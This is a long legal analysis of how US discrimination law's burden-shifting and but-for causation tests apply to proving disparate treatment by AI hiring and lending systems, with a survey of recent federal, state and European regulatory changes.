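# Proving Disparate Treatment by AI Decision Systems: What Discrimination Law's Proof Structures Offer

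## The legal claim, the three steps of proof, and the systems being judged

Discrimination law forbids employers, lenders, landlords and certain other bodies to treat a person worse because of a protected trait, such as race, sex, age or disability. In the United States, lawyers call this disparate treatment. People who commit it rarely admit it, and since 1973 American courts have had a three-step method for proving it by indirect evidence. The person complaining first presents evidence that suggests discrimination, the employer then gives another reason for its decision, and the person complaining tries to show that this reason is not the real one.

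Many of the decisions that these laws cover now involve AI decision systems, meaning software that scores, ranks or decides about people. The employer or lender that uses such a system is its deployer, and the company that builds or supplies it is the vendor. When a deployer rejects someone based on a score, that person, a regulator or the deployer's own lawyers may want to know whether a protected trait caused the rejection. The three steps are the law's main existing method for answering this question, though courts developed them for decisions made by people.

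### Treatment and impact

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main federal statute on discrimination at work, bars employers from refusing to hire, dismissing or otherwise disadvantaging people because of race, color, religion, sex or national origin. A footnote in the Supreme Court's *International Brotherhood of Teamsters v. United States* (1977) defines the two claims that have grown out of the statute. In disparate treatment, the employer "simply treats some people less favorably than others" because of one of these traits. Proof of a discriminatory motive is critical, though a court can sometimes infer the motive from the difference in treatment alone. Disparate impact concerns a practice that is neutral on its face but falls more harshly on one group and is not justified by business necessity. This claim requires no proof of motive. The nearest EU and UK counterparts are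 direct discrimination (for treatment) and indirect discrimination (for impact).

Suppose a warehouse company requires every applicant to lift a 40-kilogram crate. Of the 200 men who apply, 160 pass, and of the 100 women, 30 pass. If a woman who failed learns that the company still hired 12 of the 40 men who failed, and none of the women, she may have a disparate treatment claim, because the company waived its rule only for men. If the company instead held everyone to the rule, her better claim is disparate impact, because men pass at a rate of 80 percent and women at 30 percent. If the heaviest parcel in the building weighs 15 kilograms, the company will struggle to explain why the job needs the test. The two claims can also overlap, as the Supreme Court noted in the same footnote. A manager who chose the 40-kilogram crate to keep women out would be engaging in disparate treatment, even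 if he then applied the test evenly.

Something like that may have happened in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the case in which the Supreme Court first recognized the impact claim. Duke Power required new employees in all but its lowest-paying departments to have a high school diploma or pass a general intelligence test, and the requirements disproportionately shut out Black workers. Scherer, King and Mrkonich, in *Applying Old Rules to New Tools*, think the company probably intended that result, since it imposed many of the requirements immediately after the 1964 Act passed. The appeals court found no racial purpose and let the requirements stand. The Supreme Court reversed because the company had not shown that either requirement was related to job performance, and it did not require proof of a racial purpose. The Justice Department has since concluded, in a June 9, 2026 opinion described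 by Morenoff (2026), that reading Title VII to allow impact claims exceeds federal power under the Constitution.

Statistics can support either claim. In *Teamsters*, a disparate treatment case, the government sued a trucking company with 1,828 long-distance drivers. Eight were Black, and the company had hired all eight after the litigation began. Between July 1965 and January 1969, it had hired hundreds of long-distance drivers, none of them Black. Witnesses also described more than 40 specific incidents of discrimination, and the Supreme Court agreed that the company had intentionally treated minority workers worse. The Court also cautioned that an employer can rebut statistics like any other evidence.

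### McDonnell Douglas v. Green

An individual rejected applicant usually has much less evidence than the government had in *Teamsters*. The Supreme Court set out a method of proof for that situation in *McDonnell Douglas Corp. v. Green* (1973).

Percy Green, a Black mechanic and laboratory technician and long-time civil rights activist, worked for the aircraft manufacturer McDonnell Douglas in St. Louis from 1956 until August 1964, when the company laid him off in a general workforce reduction. He protested that his discharge and the company's hiring were racially motivated. In one protest, a "stall-in", drivers set out to block the main roads to the plant during the morning rush hour. Green stopped his car on one of those roads and refused to move it when the police asked. They arrested him, and he pleaded guilty to obstructing traffic. In July 1965, protesters chained shut the front door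 of a downtown building with company employees inside, but the extent of Green's involvement remained uncertain. About three weeks later, the company advertised for mechanics. Green applied, and the company rejected him because of the two protests.

Green had blocked the road, as the company said, but no outsider could observe whether the company would have overlooked the same conduct by a white mechanic.

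The Court's answer was an order of proof. The claimant begins with a prima facie case, a first showing that obliges the other side to answer. It had four elements in Green's situation:

1. He belonged to a racial minority.
2. He applied, with the right qualifications, for a job that the employer was trying to fill.
3. The employer rejected him despite those qualifications.
4. The employer then kept the position open and went on looking for people with qualifications like his.

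Green met all four elements. The company wanted mechanics, did not dispute that he was qualified, and conceded that his past work had been "satisfactory". Meeting the elements rules out the most common innocent explanations for a rejection, that there was no vacancy or that the applicant could not do the job. This is not direct evidence of motive, but it makes the rejection look suspicious enough to call for an explanation from the employer.

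At the second step, the employer must state a legitimate, nondiscriminatory reason. The appeals court considered McDonnell Douglas's reason too "subjective" to carry much weight. The Supreme Court disagreed, reasoning that Title VII does not require a company to rehire someone who deliberately broke the law to disrupt it.

The third step gives the claimant a fair chance to show that the employer's reason is a pretext, a stated reason that was not the real one. The Supreme Court considered it especially relevant if the company had kept or rehired white employees whose acts against it were of "comparable seriousness". Lawyers call such a person a comparator, someone like the claimant in the relevant respects but without the protected trait. McDonnell Douglas could refuse people who had disrupted its plant, but "only if this criterion is applied alike to members of all races". The Court also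 pointed to how the company had treated Green while he worked there, how it had reacted to his lawful protests, and its general record of minority employment, but it warned that workforce figures may not settle an individual decision when the employer has an otherwise good reason for it.

The Court then sent the case back for trial. Green could not prove pretext and lost, according to Gutman, a professor at the Florida Institute of Technology.

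Courts still use the three steps half a century after the case that established them. The Congressional Research Service's *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2026) lists age, disability, housing and contract discrimination among the claims to which courts have extended them. The paper is named after a 2025 Supreme Court case in which a heterosexual woman alleged that a state agency had passed her over for promotion and demoted her because of her sexual orientation. The Court restated the three steps and held that members of a majority group must make the same first showing as anyone else. It also repeated an old instruction that judges should not make the first showing "rigid, mechanized, or ritualistic". The framework has serious critics, including Justice Thomas and Widiss (*Proving Discrimination by the Text*), but it remains the prevailing one.

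### Who has to persuade whom

The opinion in Green's case put a "burden" on the employer at the second step, but lower courts disagreed about whether this was a burden of production or a burden of persuasion. A burden of production is a duty to offer evidence of a reason, without having to convince the court that the reason is true. A burden of persuasion is a duty to convince the court, and the side that bears it loses if the evidence is evenly balanced.

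The Supreme Court settled the matter in *Texas Department of Community Affairs v. Burdine* (1981, reproduced by FindLaw). The claimant had worked in a state job-training division that its federal funder considered badly run. When the agency reorganized the division, its director dismissed her and two others and kept a man as the only professional employee. He testified that the three had not worked well together. The appeals court held that this testimony was not enough. It required the agency to prove its reason by the weight of the evidence and to prove that the man was better qualified than the claimant.

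A unanimous Supreme Court rejected both requirements. Only the burden of production moves to the employer. It must bring admissible evidence of its reason, so a lawyer's argument or a line in the written defense will not do, but it need not persuade anyone that the reason was what actually moved it. The burden of persuasion stays with the claimant from beginning to end. If the employer offers nothing at all, the presumption from the first showing stands and the claimant wins. If it does offer a reason, the presumption falls away, though the evidence behind it stays in the case. The claimant can then succeed by persuading the court that discrimination was the likelier motive, or by showing that the employer's explanation does not deserve belief. (How much disbelief alone is worth took two more Supreme Court cases, *Hicks* and *Reeves*, to sort out.)

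The appeals court had worried that an employer who only has to state a reason could make one up. The Supreme Court replied that the reason must be clear and reasonably specific, that an employer who wants to win will normally try to prove it anyway, and that the claimant can test it through pretrial discovery, the procedure for obtaining the other side's documents and testimony. How much discovery helps the claimant depends largely on what evidence exists. In impact claims, by contrast, once the claimant has shown that a test selects one group at a significantly different rate, the employer has to show that the test is job related, as Scherer and colleagues explain.

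The claimant's burden of persuasion is modest. In *E.M.D. Sales, Inc. v. Carrera* (2025), a case about overtime pay, the Supreme Court confirmed that the ordinary civil standard, preponderance of the evidence, also governs Title VII cases. Under this standard, the claimant must show that discrimination is more likely than not, meaning a probability above 50 percent. A judge who finds the two accounts equally likely should therefore find for the employer. The Court justified the standard on the ground that it splits the risk of a wrong result roughly evenly between the parties. The workers had objected that employers control most of the evidence. The Court accepted that employers hold "most of the cards" in Title VII cases too, but it kept the standard.

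Under *Burdine*, therefore, the claimant loses when the evidence leaves a judge unable to say whether race or the stated reason explains a rejection. Such cases could become common if the decisions come from software that nobody can interpret.

### Three kinds of system

Take the warehouse company again, now sorting 2,000 applications for supervisor posts. It could do this with three quite different kinds of system.

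The simplest system is a hand-written rule. Suppose a company gives applicants two points for each year of experience and five for a forklift license, and rejects anyone who scores below twelve. A person with four years of experience and no license scores eight and is rejected. An investigator can read the whole rule, see whether it uses sex or race, and apply it by hand to any file with the same result every time. But reading the rule won't reveal the author's purpose in setting the cut-off at twelve. Duke Power's diploma requirement posed the same problem, and the evidence of purpose is still emails, minutes, testimony and timing.

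The second kind is a model whose scoring rule is derived from past decisions or their results instead of written by a person. A developer assembles records of earlier applicants or employees, labels each with an outcome, and runs a procedure to adjust the model's internal numbers (its parameters) until its predictions fit the labels as closely as possible. Scherer and colleagues give the example of predicting the latest performance ratings of 100 current employees from their education and years of experience when hired. Real datasets can include thousands of people with thousands of attributes each, some with no obvious connection to the job. The choice of label matters a great deal. If the label is "our managers hired this person", and the managers preferred men, then a model that predicts the label well may reproduce that preference even if no one at the company still wants it.

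An investigator with full access can inspect the training records, the labels and the list of inputs, but the model itself is harder to interpret. In a simple statistical model, each input has a weight, so the investigator can see how much a year of experience adds to the score. Deep learning passes the inputs through many layers of calculation and adjusts the parameters thousands or millions of times. The final parameters no longer correspond to the original inputs in any way that a person can easily state, and Scherer and colleagues conclude that such a model can be opaque even to its own developer. Re-running the model is much easier than interpreting it. A stored copy will normally give the same file the same score, so the investigator can change a single entry and see whether the score changes. Without a stored copy, this may be impossible, because some vendors retrain their models on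 new data, and the version that rejected an applicant in March may no longer exist by the time she sues.

The third kind is a language model, the technology behind chatbots, which the deployer prompts to evaluate a file. The deployer attaches the application to an instruction such as "rate this applicant from 1 to 10 for a supervisor post and give your reasons". The model learned from a very large amount of general text and from further tuning by its developer, and typically not from the deployer's hiring records. The deployer has the prompt, the file and the output, but usually has little idea what in the training might affect the score. Even where the model's parameters are public, no one can identify a hiring policy by reading them.

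Language models are easy to re-run, but deployers often use settings that make the choice of words partly random, so the same application may score 7 on one run and 6 on the next. A single repeat therefore proves very little. An investigator needs many runs with the same prompt and the same version of the model, which the vendor may since have updated or withdrawn. Unlike the other two kinds of system, a language model also supplies a fluent explanation of each score. That explanation is more output from the same model, and the factors it lists need not be the ones that influenced the score, so it is a poor substitute for the stated reason in the second step.

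Commercial products often mix the three. A language model might extract "years of experience" from a CV, a trained model might turn that and forty other entries into a score, and a hand-written cut-off might reject everyone below 60. A trait could enter at any of these points, and the deployer may control only the cut-off.

In *Burdine* the Court described its steps as a way to sharpen the inquiry into "the elusive factual question of intentional discrimination". The question was elusive because courts had to infer a person's motive from outside evidence. No one could resubmit Percy Green's 1965 application with only his race changed, so the law relied on comparisons with white employees who had done something similar, and they might not have been similar enough. Someone with a working copy of an AI decision system can run almost exactly that test. But the steps are meant to expose a motive,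 which the *Teamsters* footnote calls critical to a treatment claim, and a points table or a trained model does not have one in the ordinary sense. Neither does a language model, even if it prints reasons. The question is how far a method for inferring human motives can guide someone who can repeat the decision at will and may find no motive behind it.

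## Finding out which standard regulators apply

Before rerunning a decision, an investigator needs to know whether the applicable rule forbids disparate treatment, disparate impact or both, because a test designed to detect one can miss the other. In the United States, which rule applies now depends heavily on who brings the case. Between January 2025 and July 2026, the federal agencies that police hiring and consumer lending largely stopped pursuing disparate impact claims. But Congress did not change Title VII, and private claimants and many states can still rely on disparate impact.

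### The EEOC's guidance and its removal

The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) enforces Title VII. Its Title VII guidance on AI decision systems, *Assessing Adverse Impact in Software, Algorithms, and Artificial Intelligence* (2023), lacked the force of law. It advised employers to check whether a system selected one group at a "substantially" lower rate than another. In its example, 80 white and 40 Black applicants take a personality test scored by an algorithm, and 48 of the white applicants (60 percent) and 12 of the Black applicants (30 percent) advance. The four-fifths rule, a US rule of thumb, flags any group whose selection rate is below 80 percent of the highest group's rate. The Black applicants' rate is 50 percent of the white applicants' rate, so the rule flags this test.

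The four-fifths rule comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four federal agencies adopted in 1978. The EEOC cautioned that smaller gaps may matter when an employer makes many selections, and that courts often prefer a test of statistical significance. The rule can also miss large differences in failure rates when most applicants pass. If 96 percent of men and 80 percent of women pass a first screening, the ratio is 83 percent, which is above the rule's 80 percent threshold, even though women fail five times as often as men.

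The agency also warned employers that they could be liable for a vendor's system even if the vendor had wrongly assured them that it was fair. Developing a model can produce several versions that work about equally well, so an employer might also be liable for rejecting a less discriminatory version it had considered.

The document contained almost nothing about disparate treatment, which the EEOC stated was "not the focus". An applicant who suspected in 2023 that a résumé screener had marked her down for being Black would have found in it a way to compare group pass rates and a link for filing a complaint.

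The EEOC took the document off its website on January 27, 2025. According to *AI Guidance About-Face Shouldn't Alter Employers' Approach* (Cullen, 2025), the removal followed President Trump's order for a review of Biden-era AI policies. *Gone but Not Forgotten* (2025), by the law firm Cooley, lists a May 2022 document among the other removals. On March 21, 2026, the National Law Review (2026) tried to open the agency's AI page and got an error message. The loss matters to anyone working on disparate impact, but the guidance contained little that would help prove disparate treatment.

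### The federal retreat from impact

On April 23, 2025, the president signed Executive Order 14281, *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy* (Federal Register, 2025). Its stated policy is to eliminate disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible", as quoted in the National Association of Realtors' *Executive Order Targets Disparate Impact Liability*. The order directs agencies to give such cases low priority and to reassess pending investigations, lawsuits and consent judgments, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Landmark Order to Restore Equality of Opportunity* (2025). The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, a coalition of advocacy groups, responded with *Trump's Executive Order: Fundamentally Misunderstanding the Law*.

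An executive order cannot amend a statute, but it can change what federal lawyers work on. Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026) concludes that the EEOC cannot pursue disparate impact claims over algorithmic screening while obeying the order. The agency made this formal on June 4, 2026. Its *National Enforcement Plan* (2026) puts disparate treatment claims first, keeps impact theories out of investigations as far as possible, and rules out starting or continuing impact litigation. The stated reason is that intentional discrimination is inherently "more egregious".

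That may help someone with a treatment claim against an AI decision system, but the plan does not mention AI, and most of its examples concern diversity programs and preferences for foreign workers. The closest fit is an item on "candidate evaluation methods that consider protected characteristics", which seems to cover a scoring model that takes race or sex as an input. It would be harder to argue that the item covers a model that picks up the same information indirectly.

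The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) has also dropped impact as a basis for liability under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, the federal ban on discrimination in credit. The change amends Regulation B, which implements the Act. It was published on April 22, 2026 and took effect on July 21. Lenders are still liable for unequal treatment, including choosing neutral criteria as stand-ins for a protected trait, and examiners can still compare the files of similar borrowers. Courts can interpret the Act differently from the CFPB, but the Act protects lenders who follow an official rule in good faith, so a private impact claim over credit now faces an obstacle that a claim over hiring does not. The Fair Housing Act also covers mortgages, and the Supreme Court recognized impact claims under it in 2015.

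### The Justice Department's opinion of June 9, 2026

The Office of Legal Counsel, which advises federal agencies on the law, makes the constitutional argument for the retreat in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026). The EEOC's chair had asked whether Title VII's impact provisions were constitutional as the agency applied them, and the office answered that they were not.

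The argument starts from equal protection, the constitutional guarantee that bars the government from treating people differently by race. The government also may not pressure private employers to do so. The Office thinks impact liability creates that pressure, since nearly every job requirement affects some group more than another, and an employer that fears a lawsuit over unequal results has a reason to adjust them. Its main example is *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). White firefighters in New Haven, Connecticut, had outperformed others on a promotion exam, and the city threw out the results for fear of an impact claim. The Supreme Court held that this was disparate treatment, because the city lacked strong evidence that it would have lost such a claim.

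The Office turned to voting law for a solution. In *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026), the Supreme Court limited part of the Voting Rights Act to circumstances that support "a strong inference" of intentional discrimination. The Office reads Title VII the same way, so that disparate impact serves to "smoke out" hidden intent, a phrase it takes from Justice Scalia. Impact claims formally remain available, but under much tighter conditions.

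Suppose the warehouse company's hiring model advances 60 percent of men and 30 percent of women. Under the 2023 guidance, the company would normally have to show that the model measures skills the job needs. On the Office's reading, a rejected woman must first show that the model itself caused the gap. The company can then defend the model by showing that it reasonably serves a valid business purpose, and the Office presumes that ordinary selection procedures are job related. To win, she must identify another method that works just as well, costs no more and has less impact, and she loses if its cost or effectiveness is "reasonably debatable".

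This last condition could be easier to meet with software than with a written exam because, as the EEOC had observed, developers often have several comparably good models to choose from. If the vendor's records show that a version with the same accuracy and price advanced far more women, and the company turned it down, a court could strongly infer discrimination even on the Office's reading. But the Office also regards neutral steps as intentional discrimination if an employer takes them "motivated by the purpose of altering racial balance". A company that switches models to close a racial gap may therefore be engaging in disparate treatment, even though refusing to switch may be evidence of disparate treatment. These positions are hard to reconcile, and they leave a deployer with two equally good models no obviously safe choice.

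### How strong the opinion is, and what it leaves alone

The opinion is advice within the executive branch. The Employer Handbook's *The DOJ Called the EEOC's Disparate-Impact Guidelines Unconstitutional* (2026) points out that an employee's lawyer could file a disparate-impact claim in federal court the next day, and that nobody has tested whether reasoning from voting cases applies to employment.

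The Office's reading would have to overcome precedents that cut against it. In *Griggs*, the Supreme Court ruled against Duke Power despite a finding of no discriminatory purpose. The Office doubts that finding, because the company ran segregated facilities and introduced a new test requirement on the day Title VII took effect. The doubt is fair, but the Court did not rest its decision on suspicion of intent. It wrote that the absence of intent "does not redeem" a practice of this kind. Congress then wrote impact claims into the statute in 1991, partly to return to employers the burden of persuasion on business necessity, which the Court had moved to claimants. A presumption that selection procedures are job related would shift much of that burden to claimants again. The Office's best answer is that courts should choose any plausible reading that avoids a constitutional conflict. It is uncertain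 whether a majority of the present Supreme Court would agree, and lawyers quoted in Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026) see the opinion as groundwork for asking the Court to revisit *Griggs*.

The Supreme Court allowed impact claims for older workers in 2005 under a different statute, and the Office expressly leaves those claims aside because age does not raise the same constitutional problem. The Office also accepts that statistics can help prove intent, citing *Teamsters* with approval. An investigator can therefore still use a hiring gap as evidence in a treatment claim, even before an agency that will no longer treat the gap as a violation in itself.

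The evidence may become harder to find. The law firm Ogletree Deakins reports that the EEOC plans to end the annual reports in which larger employers break down their workforces by race and sex. Dubravka Tosic, who analyzes statistics for employment cases, told Bloomberg Government that these figures help both sides in a lawsuit. She still advises employers to collect their own. Stefanie Camfield, whom Bloomberg Government also interviewed, tells clients that much of what they do now is unlikely to reach a court before the president leaves office.

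The EEOC also voted in October to withdraw its 2012 guidance on applicants with criminal records, as Colvin (2026) reported in *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance*. It has also sent the White House a proposal to rescind the Uniform Guidelines, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. Rescinding them would remove the four-fifths rule from federal guidance, but anyone could still calculate the ratio of selection rates, and New York City requires a very similar calculation.

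### What states, cities and European bodies ask for

New York City has enforced its bias-audit law, Local Law 144, since July 2023. An employer may use an automated tool to screen candidates for hiring or promotion only if an independent auditor has examined the tool within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the results. The auditor calculates the selection rate for each sex, each racial or ethnic group and each combination of the two, then divides each rate by the highest group's rate. If the tool gives scores, the auditor instead uses the share of each group that scores above the median. The law sets no minimum ratio, so the law allows an employer whose audit shows a ratio of 40 percent to keep using the tool after publishing the summary.

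Texas took almost the opposite approach. Its AI law, in force since January 1, 2026, forbids developing or deploying a system with intent to discriminate unlawfully, and disparate impact alone is not enough to show that intent. Only the state attorney general can enforce the law. It doesn't require routine testing, but the attorney general can demand information about a system's training data, inputs and outputs. A company that discovers a violation through its own testing may have a defense, which gives companies some reason to test.

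California's employment regulations on automated decision systems, in force since October 1, 2025, cover both disparate treatment and disparate impact. Under them, whether an employer tested for bias is relevant to a claim or defense, as are the quality of the testing, its results and the employer's response, though the regulations do not require testing. Employers must also keep records for four years, which may be just as useful to a claimant.

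An amendment to the Illinois Human Rights Act took effect on January 1, 2026. Husch Blackwell's *AI and Workplace Discrimination* summarizes it as forbidding employers to use AI in a way that results in discrimination. The statutory wording concerns the system's effect on people, so a claimant has at least a good argument that they don't need to prove intent. The amendment does not prescribe a statistical test.

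Colorado's standard is the hardest to determine. Its 2024 AI act covered unlawful "differential treatment or impact" and required deployers to use reasonable care and carry out yearly impact assessments. The legislature postponed the act's start date from February to June 30, 2026, and kept debating a rewrite. Anyone relying on Colorado law will need to check which text applied on the date of the challenged decision.

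The 2025 order directed the attorney general to determine whether federal law overrides state impact rules, according to the National Association of Realtors. Until a court or Congress decides that it does, the state rules still bind employers.

The United Kingdom and the European Union never tied their basic test for discrimination to a ratio. Under the UK's Equality Act 2010 and the EU's equality directives, a claimant can allege direct or indirect discrimination, and rules on the burden of proof can require the deployer to explain itself. In 2022 the Equality and Human Rights Commission, the regulator for Great Britain, published guidance on AI for public bodies, which have a legal duty to consider how their decisions affect people with different protected traits. It covers assessing those effects before using a system and monitoring them afterwards. In *Bridges* (2020), the Court of Appeal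 found that South Wales Police had breached the duty because it had never properly checked whether its facial recognition software was biased by race or sex. EU equality bodies have pressed for similar scrutiny through their network, Equinet. Such an assessment can include a search for direct discrimination but is not guaranteed to.

| Rule | What the claimant or regulator must show | Test it calls for | Could that test reveal unequal treatment? |
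|---|---|---|---|
| Title VII, private claim | Treatment or impact | None prescribed | Depends on the evidence the parties obtain |
| EEOC enforcement since June 2026 | Treatment | None specific to AI | Depends on the investigation |
| Regulation B since July 2026 | Treatment | None prescribed; examiners can compare files | Yes, if the files are similar enough |
| New York City, Local Law 144 | That the employer skipped the audit, publication or notice | Yearly ratios of selection or scoring rates | No |
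| Texas AI law | Intent to discriminate | None prescribed; the state can demand data | Possibly, if the data include individual inputs and outputs |
| California regulations | Treatment or impact | None required, but testing counts as evidence | Yes, if the employer tests for it |
| Illinois amendment | Discriminatory effect | None prescribed | Depends on the evidence |
| Colorado act as passed in 2024 | Treatment or impact; lack of reasonable care | Yearly impact assessment | Only if the assessment looks beyond group rates |
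| UK Equality Act | Direct or indirect discrimination | For public bodies, assessment and monitoring | Only if they examine individual decisions |
| EU equality directives | Direct or indirect discrimination | None prescribed | Depends on the evidence |

### Why selection-rate ratios cannot answer a treatment question

New York's test is the most concrete in the table, but it doesn't help show disparate treatment. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply to the warehouse company, and its system advances everyone who scores at least 60. On their qualifications alone, 50 of the men and 60 of the women would reach that score. But the system takes five points off every woman's score, which drops ten of those 60 women below the cutoff. Fifty men and fifty women advance, so the ratio of their selection rates is 100 percent, even though ten women were rejected because of their sex.

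Now suppose that the system ignores sex and advances only people with a forklift license, which 50 of the men and 25 of the women hold. The women's selection rate is half the men's, well under four-fifths. But the system also rejects every man without a license, and changing a rejected woman's recorded sex would not help her. She may have a strong impact claim, particularly if supervisors never drive forklifts. She has no treatment claim unless the company chose the requirement to keep women out.

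The ratio can wrongly clear some systems and wrongly flag others because it compares the results of different people, who may have different qualifications. A treatment claim depends on whether the same person would have done better with a different trait. Changing the threshold can't fix this mismatch, and raising it from 80 to 95 percent would still clear the system that docks women five points.

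A New York audit can also miss a large difference in impact when a tool scores candidates, because it compares the shares of men and women who score above the median. Those shares may be equal at a median of, say, 55, while the employer interviews only people who score above 85, nearly all of them men.

A balanced total does not protect the deployer either. In *Furnco Construction Corp. v. Waters* (1978), the Supreme Court held that a racially balanced workforce does not excuse discrimination against a particular applicant. Lopsided totals can be useful evidence of disparate treatment, as they were in *Teamsters*, but few audits will produce totals that lopsided. An investigator who receives a New York audit summary should ask for the records behind it, because the auditor may have worked from individual scores, which can be matched to applicants' files.

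## Choosing a route of proof

The three-step method is one of several ways to prove disparate treatment, and a claimant should first check whether a simpler one is available. The choice depends mostly on how much of the system she can see. If she can see that it applies a rule naming the protected trait, she can put that rule in evidence. If nobody can interpret the system but she can get a working copy, she can change the trait in her file and run the system again. If she has neither the rule nor a working copy, she must build her case from the circumstances surrounding the decision, as claimants have long done against human managers.

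### Rules that name the trait

The Los Angeles Department of Water and Power once required women to contribute 14.84 percent more to its pension fund than men on the same salary. Women live longer on average, so their pensions cost more, and nobody disputed the figures. In *City of Los Angeles Department of Water and Power v. Manhart* (1978), the Supreme Court held that the department had still violated Title VII. The statute protects individuals, and many women do not live as long as the average man. The Court asked whether the employer would have treated a person differently but for that person's sex.

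A mortality table is a scoring model with very few inputs, so *Manhart* is relevant to larger models that use sex as an input. Under *Manhart*, using sex can be illegal even if it makes the predictions more accurate, which is the defense a developer is most likely to offer.

An employer's good intentions don't make an explicitly discriminatory policy neutral either. Johnson Controls, a battery manufacturer, barred women from jobs involving lead unless they could document that they were infertile, and said it wanted to protect any children they might have. In *UAW v. Johnson Controls* (1991), the Supreme Court treated this as explicit sex discrimination because the policy singled out women on its face.

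In *Trans World Airlines v. Thurston* (1985), the Supreme Court held that the three-step method does not apply when the claimant has direct evidence of discrimination, such as an openly discriminatory rule, because the method is meant to help people who lack such evidence. TWA let captains who could no longer fly for reasons other than age, such as a medical condition, move automatically into flight engineer jobs, while captains who had to stop flying because they turned 60 could only bid for a vacancy. An employer with an openly discriminatory rule can't defeat the claim just by stating another reason. Its main remaining defense is that the job genuinely requires the trait, which is hard to prove and which Title VII does not allow for race.

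This route suits hand-written rules best. An investigator who finds a line of code that rejects everyone over 55 needs little other evidence. A prompt that tells a language model to look for "a young man" would be almost as strong. Such evidence is less often available for trained models, because developers commonly delete the columns for race and sex. If such a column remains, the investigator still has to check that it changes anyone's score.

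Courts also disagree outside employment law about what evidence can show discrimination behind a rule that looks neutral. In October 2026 the Supreme Court agreed to decide the question for admissions policies, according to Law360's *Supreme Court To Tackle Admissions Bias Circuit Split*.

### Two applications to iTutorGroup

The clearest software case so far is *EEOC v. iTutorGroup*. The iTutorGroup companies hired people in the United States to teach English online to students in China, and their application form asked for a date of birth. The EEOC sued in 2022, alleging that the companies had programmed their application software to reject women aged 55 or older and men aged 60 or older. In 2020, the software immediately rejected an applicant over 55 who had entered her real date of birth. She applied again with a more recent date of birth and otherwise identical details, and the company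 offered her an interview. The EEOC counted more than 200 qualified applicants rejected because of their age. The companies denied wrongdoing and settled in August 2023 for $365,000, so no court ruled on the evidence.

According to the EEOC, the software in this case applied a fixed age limit that a person had written. The case therefore resembles *Thurston*, although lawyers often call it the EEOC's first AI settlement.

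Her two applications were strong evidence because they came from the same person and differed in only one entry. They didn't rule out an innocent explanation, such as the company having reached a hiring limit before the first application and raised it before the second. Finding the age limit in the software would rule that out. A pair of applications like hers gives an investigator good grounds for demanding to see the software's rule, and the rule then proves the case. A single pair would have been much weaker evidence against a language model, because its scores can vary between runs, and there might have been no written age limit to find.

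The alleged limits also differed by sex. The software would have rejected a woman of 57 but not a man of 57, so she could have avoided rejection by changing either her date of birth or her sex. The EEOC sued only over age, but on those facts a sex discrimination claim looks just as strong.

### Changing one thing at a time

*Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020) is the main Supreme Court authority for the idea that one decision can have two but-for causes, each a factor without which the decision would have been different. The employers in that case had fired workers for being gay or transgender. Title VII forbids discrimination "because of" sex, and the Court read those words as requiring a but-for cause. Justice Gorsuch's opinion gives a test for finding one: "change one thing at a time and see if the outcome changes".

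Most events have several but-for causes. A crash may happen both because one driver ran a red light and because the other failed to signal a turn. In another of the opinion's examples, an employer fires any woman who supports the Yankees but tolerates male fans. He fires each of these women because of her sex, even though she could have kept her job by supporting a different team.

In statistical terms, this is a counterfactual test. An investigator with a stored copy of an AI decision system can run it by changing one factor, holding everything else fixed and comparing the outcomes.

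The warehouse company's system advances everyone who scores at least 60 but takes five points off every woman's score. Suppose that it also adds five points for a forklift license. Ana has no license, and her qualifications are worth 62 points. The system deducts five, gives her 57 and rejects her. The company says it rejected her because she has no license, and with one she would have scored 62 and advanced. But if the investigator changes only her recorded sex, she also scores 62 and advances. Both factors are but-for causes, and under *Bostock* it is enough that her sex is one of them, even though the company's explanation is true.

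The method requires judgment, because someone has to decide what counts as one thing. Gorsuch imagined two employees who are both attracted to men, one a man and the other a woman, and an employer who fires only the man. If the man were a woman, he would keep his job. Justice Alito objected in dissent that the two employees also differ in sexual orientation. He argued that the employer would also fire a woman who is attracted to women, which suggests that orientation explains both dismissals. The majority answered that an employer cannot single out gay employees without taking their sex into account. Anyone who edits the sex on a job application faces a similar choice. If Ana becomes a man on paper, her first name presumably changes too, but it is less obvious whether her years on a women's football team should also change.

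A rerun like Ana's establishes causation but not intent, which a treatment claim also requires.

### When the trait played a part but did not decide the outcome

Some people lose points because of a protected trait but would have been rejected anyway. Title VII has a separate rule for them, which began with *Price Waterhouse v. Hopkins* (1989). Ann Hopkins, a senior manager at the accounting firm Price Waterhouse, was the only woman among 88 candidates for partnership in 1982. Partners complained that she was harsh with staff, and there was evidence that she was. There was also evidence of sex stereotyping, including a partner's advice that she walk, talk and dress "more femininely". The Supreme Court held that if she proved that her sex had played a part in the decision, the firm could escape liability only by proving that it would have made the same decision if it had not considered her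 sex.

The Civil Rights Act of 1991 made the rule more generous to claimants. A claimant now establishes a violation by showing that the trait was a motivating factor, meaning that it played a part in the decision even if other factors did too. An employer that proves it would have made the same decision anyway is still liable, but a court cannot award damages or order it to hire the claimant. She can get a declaration that the employer broke the law, some forms of injunction, and her lawyers' fees. In *Desert Palace v. Costa* (2003), the Supreme Court confirmed that claimants can use this route with circumstantial evidence alone.

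Two more applicants to the warehouse company show the difference. Suppose the system also takes five points off everyone over the age of 50. Bea's qualifications are worth 50 points. Carla's are worth 64, but she is 56, so she loses five.

| Applicant | Score without deductions | Score given | Score with only her sex changed | Score with only her age changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana, 35 | 62 | 57, rejected | 62, advanced | Not applicable |
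| Bea, 35 | 50 | 45, rejected | 50, rejected | Not applicable |
| Carla, 56 | 64 | 54, rejected | 59, rejected | 59, rejected |

Bea lost five points because of her sex, but she would have been rejected even without the deduction. She has a reasonable motivating-factor claim, and the company has a good defense against most of the remedies. The company must persuade the court that it would have rejected her anyway, which is often difficult when a committee made the decision and its members have to recall their reasoning. Here, the company can rerun her file without the deduction and show that her score would have been 50.

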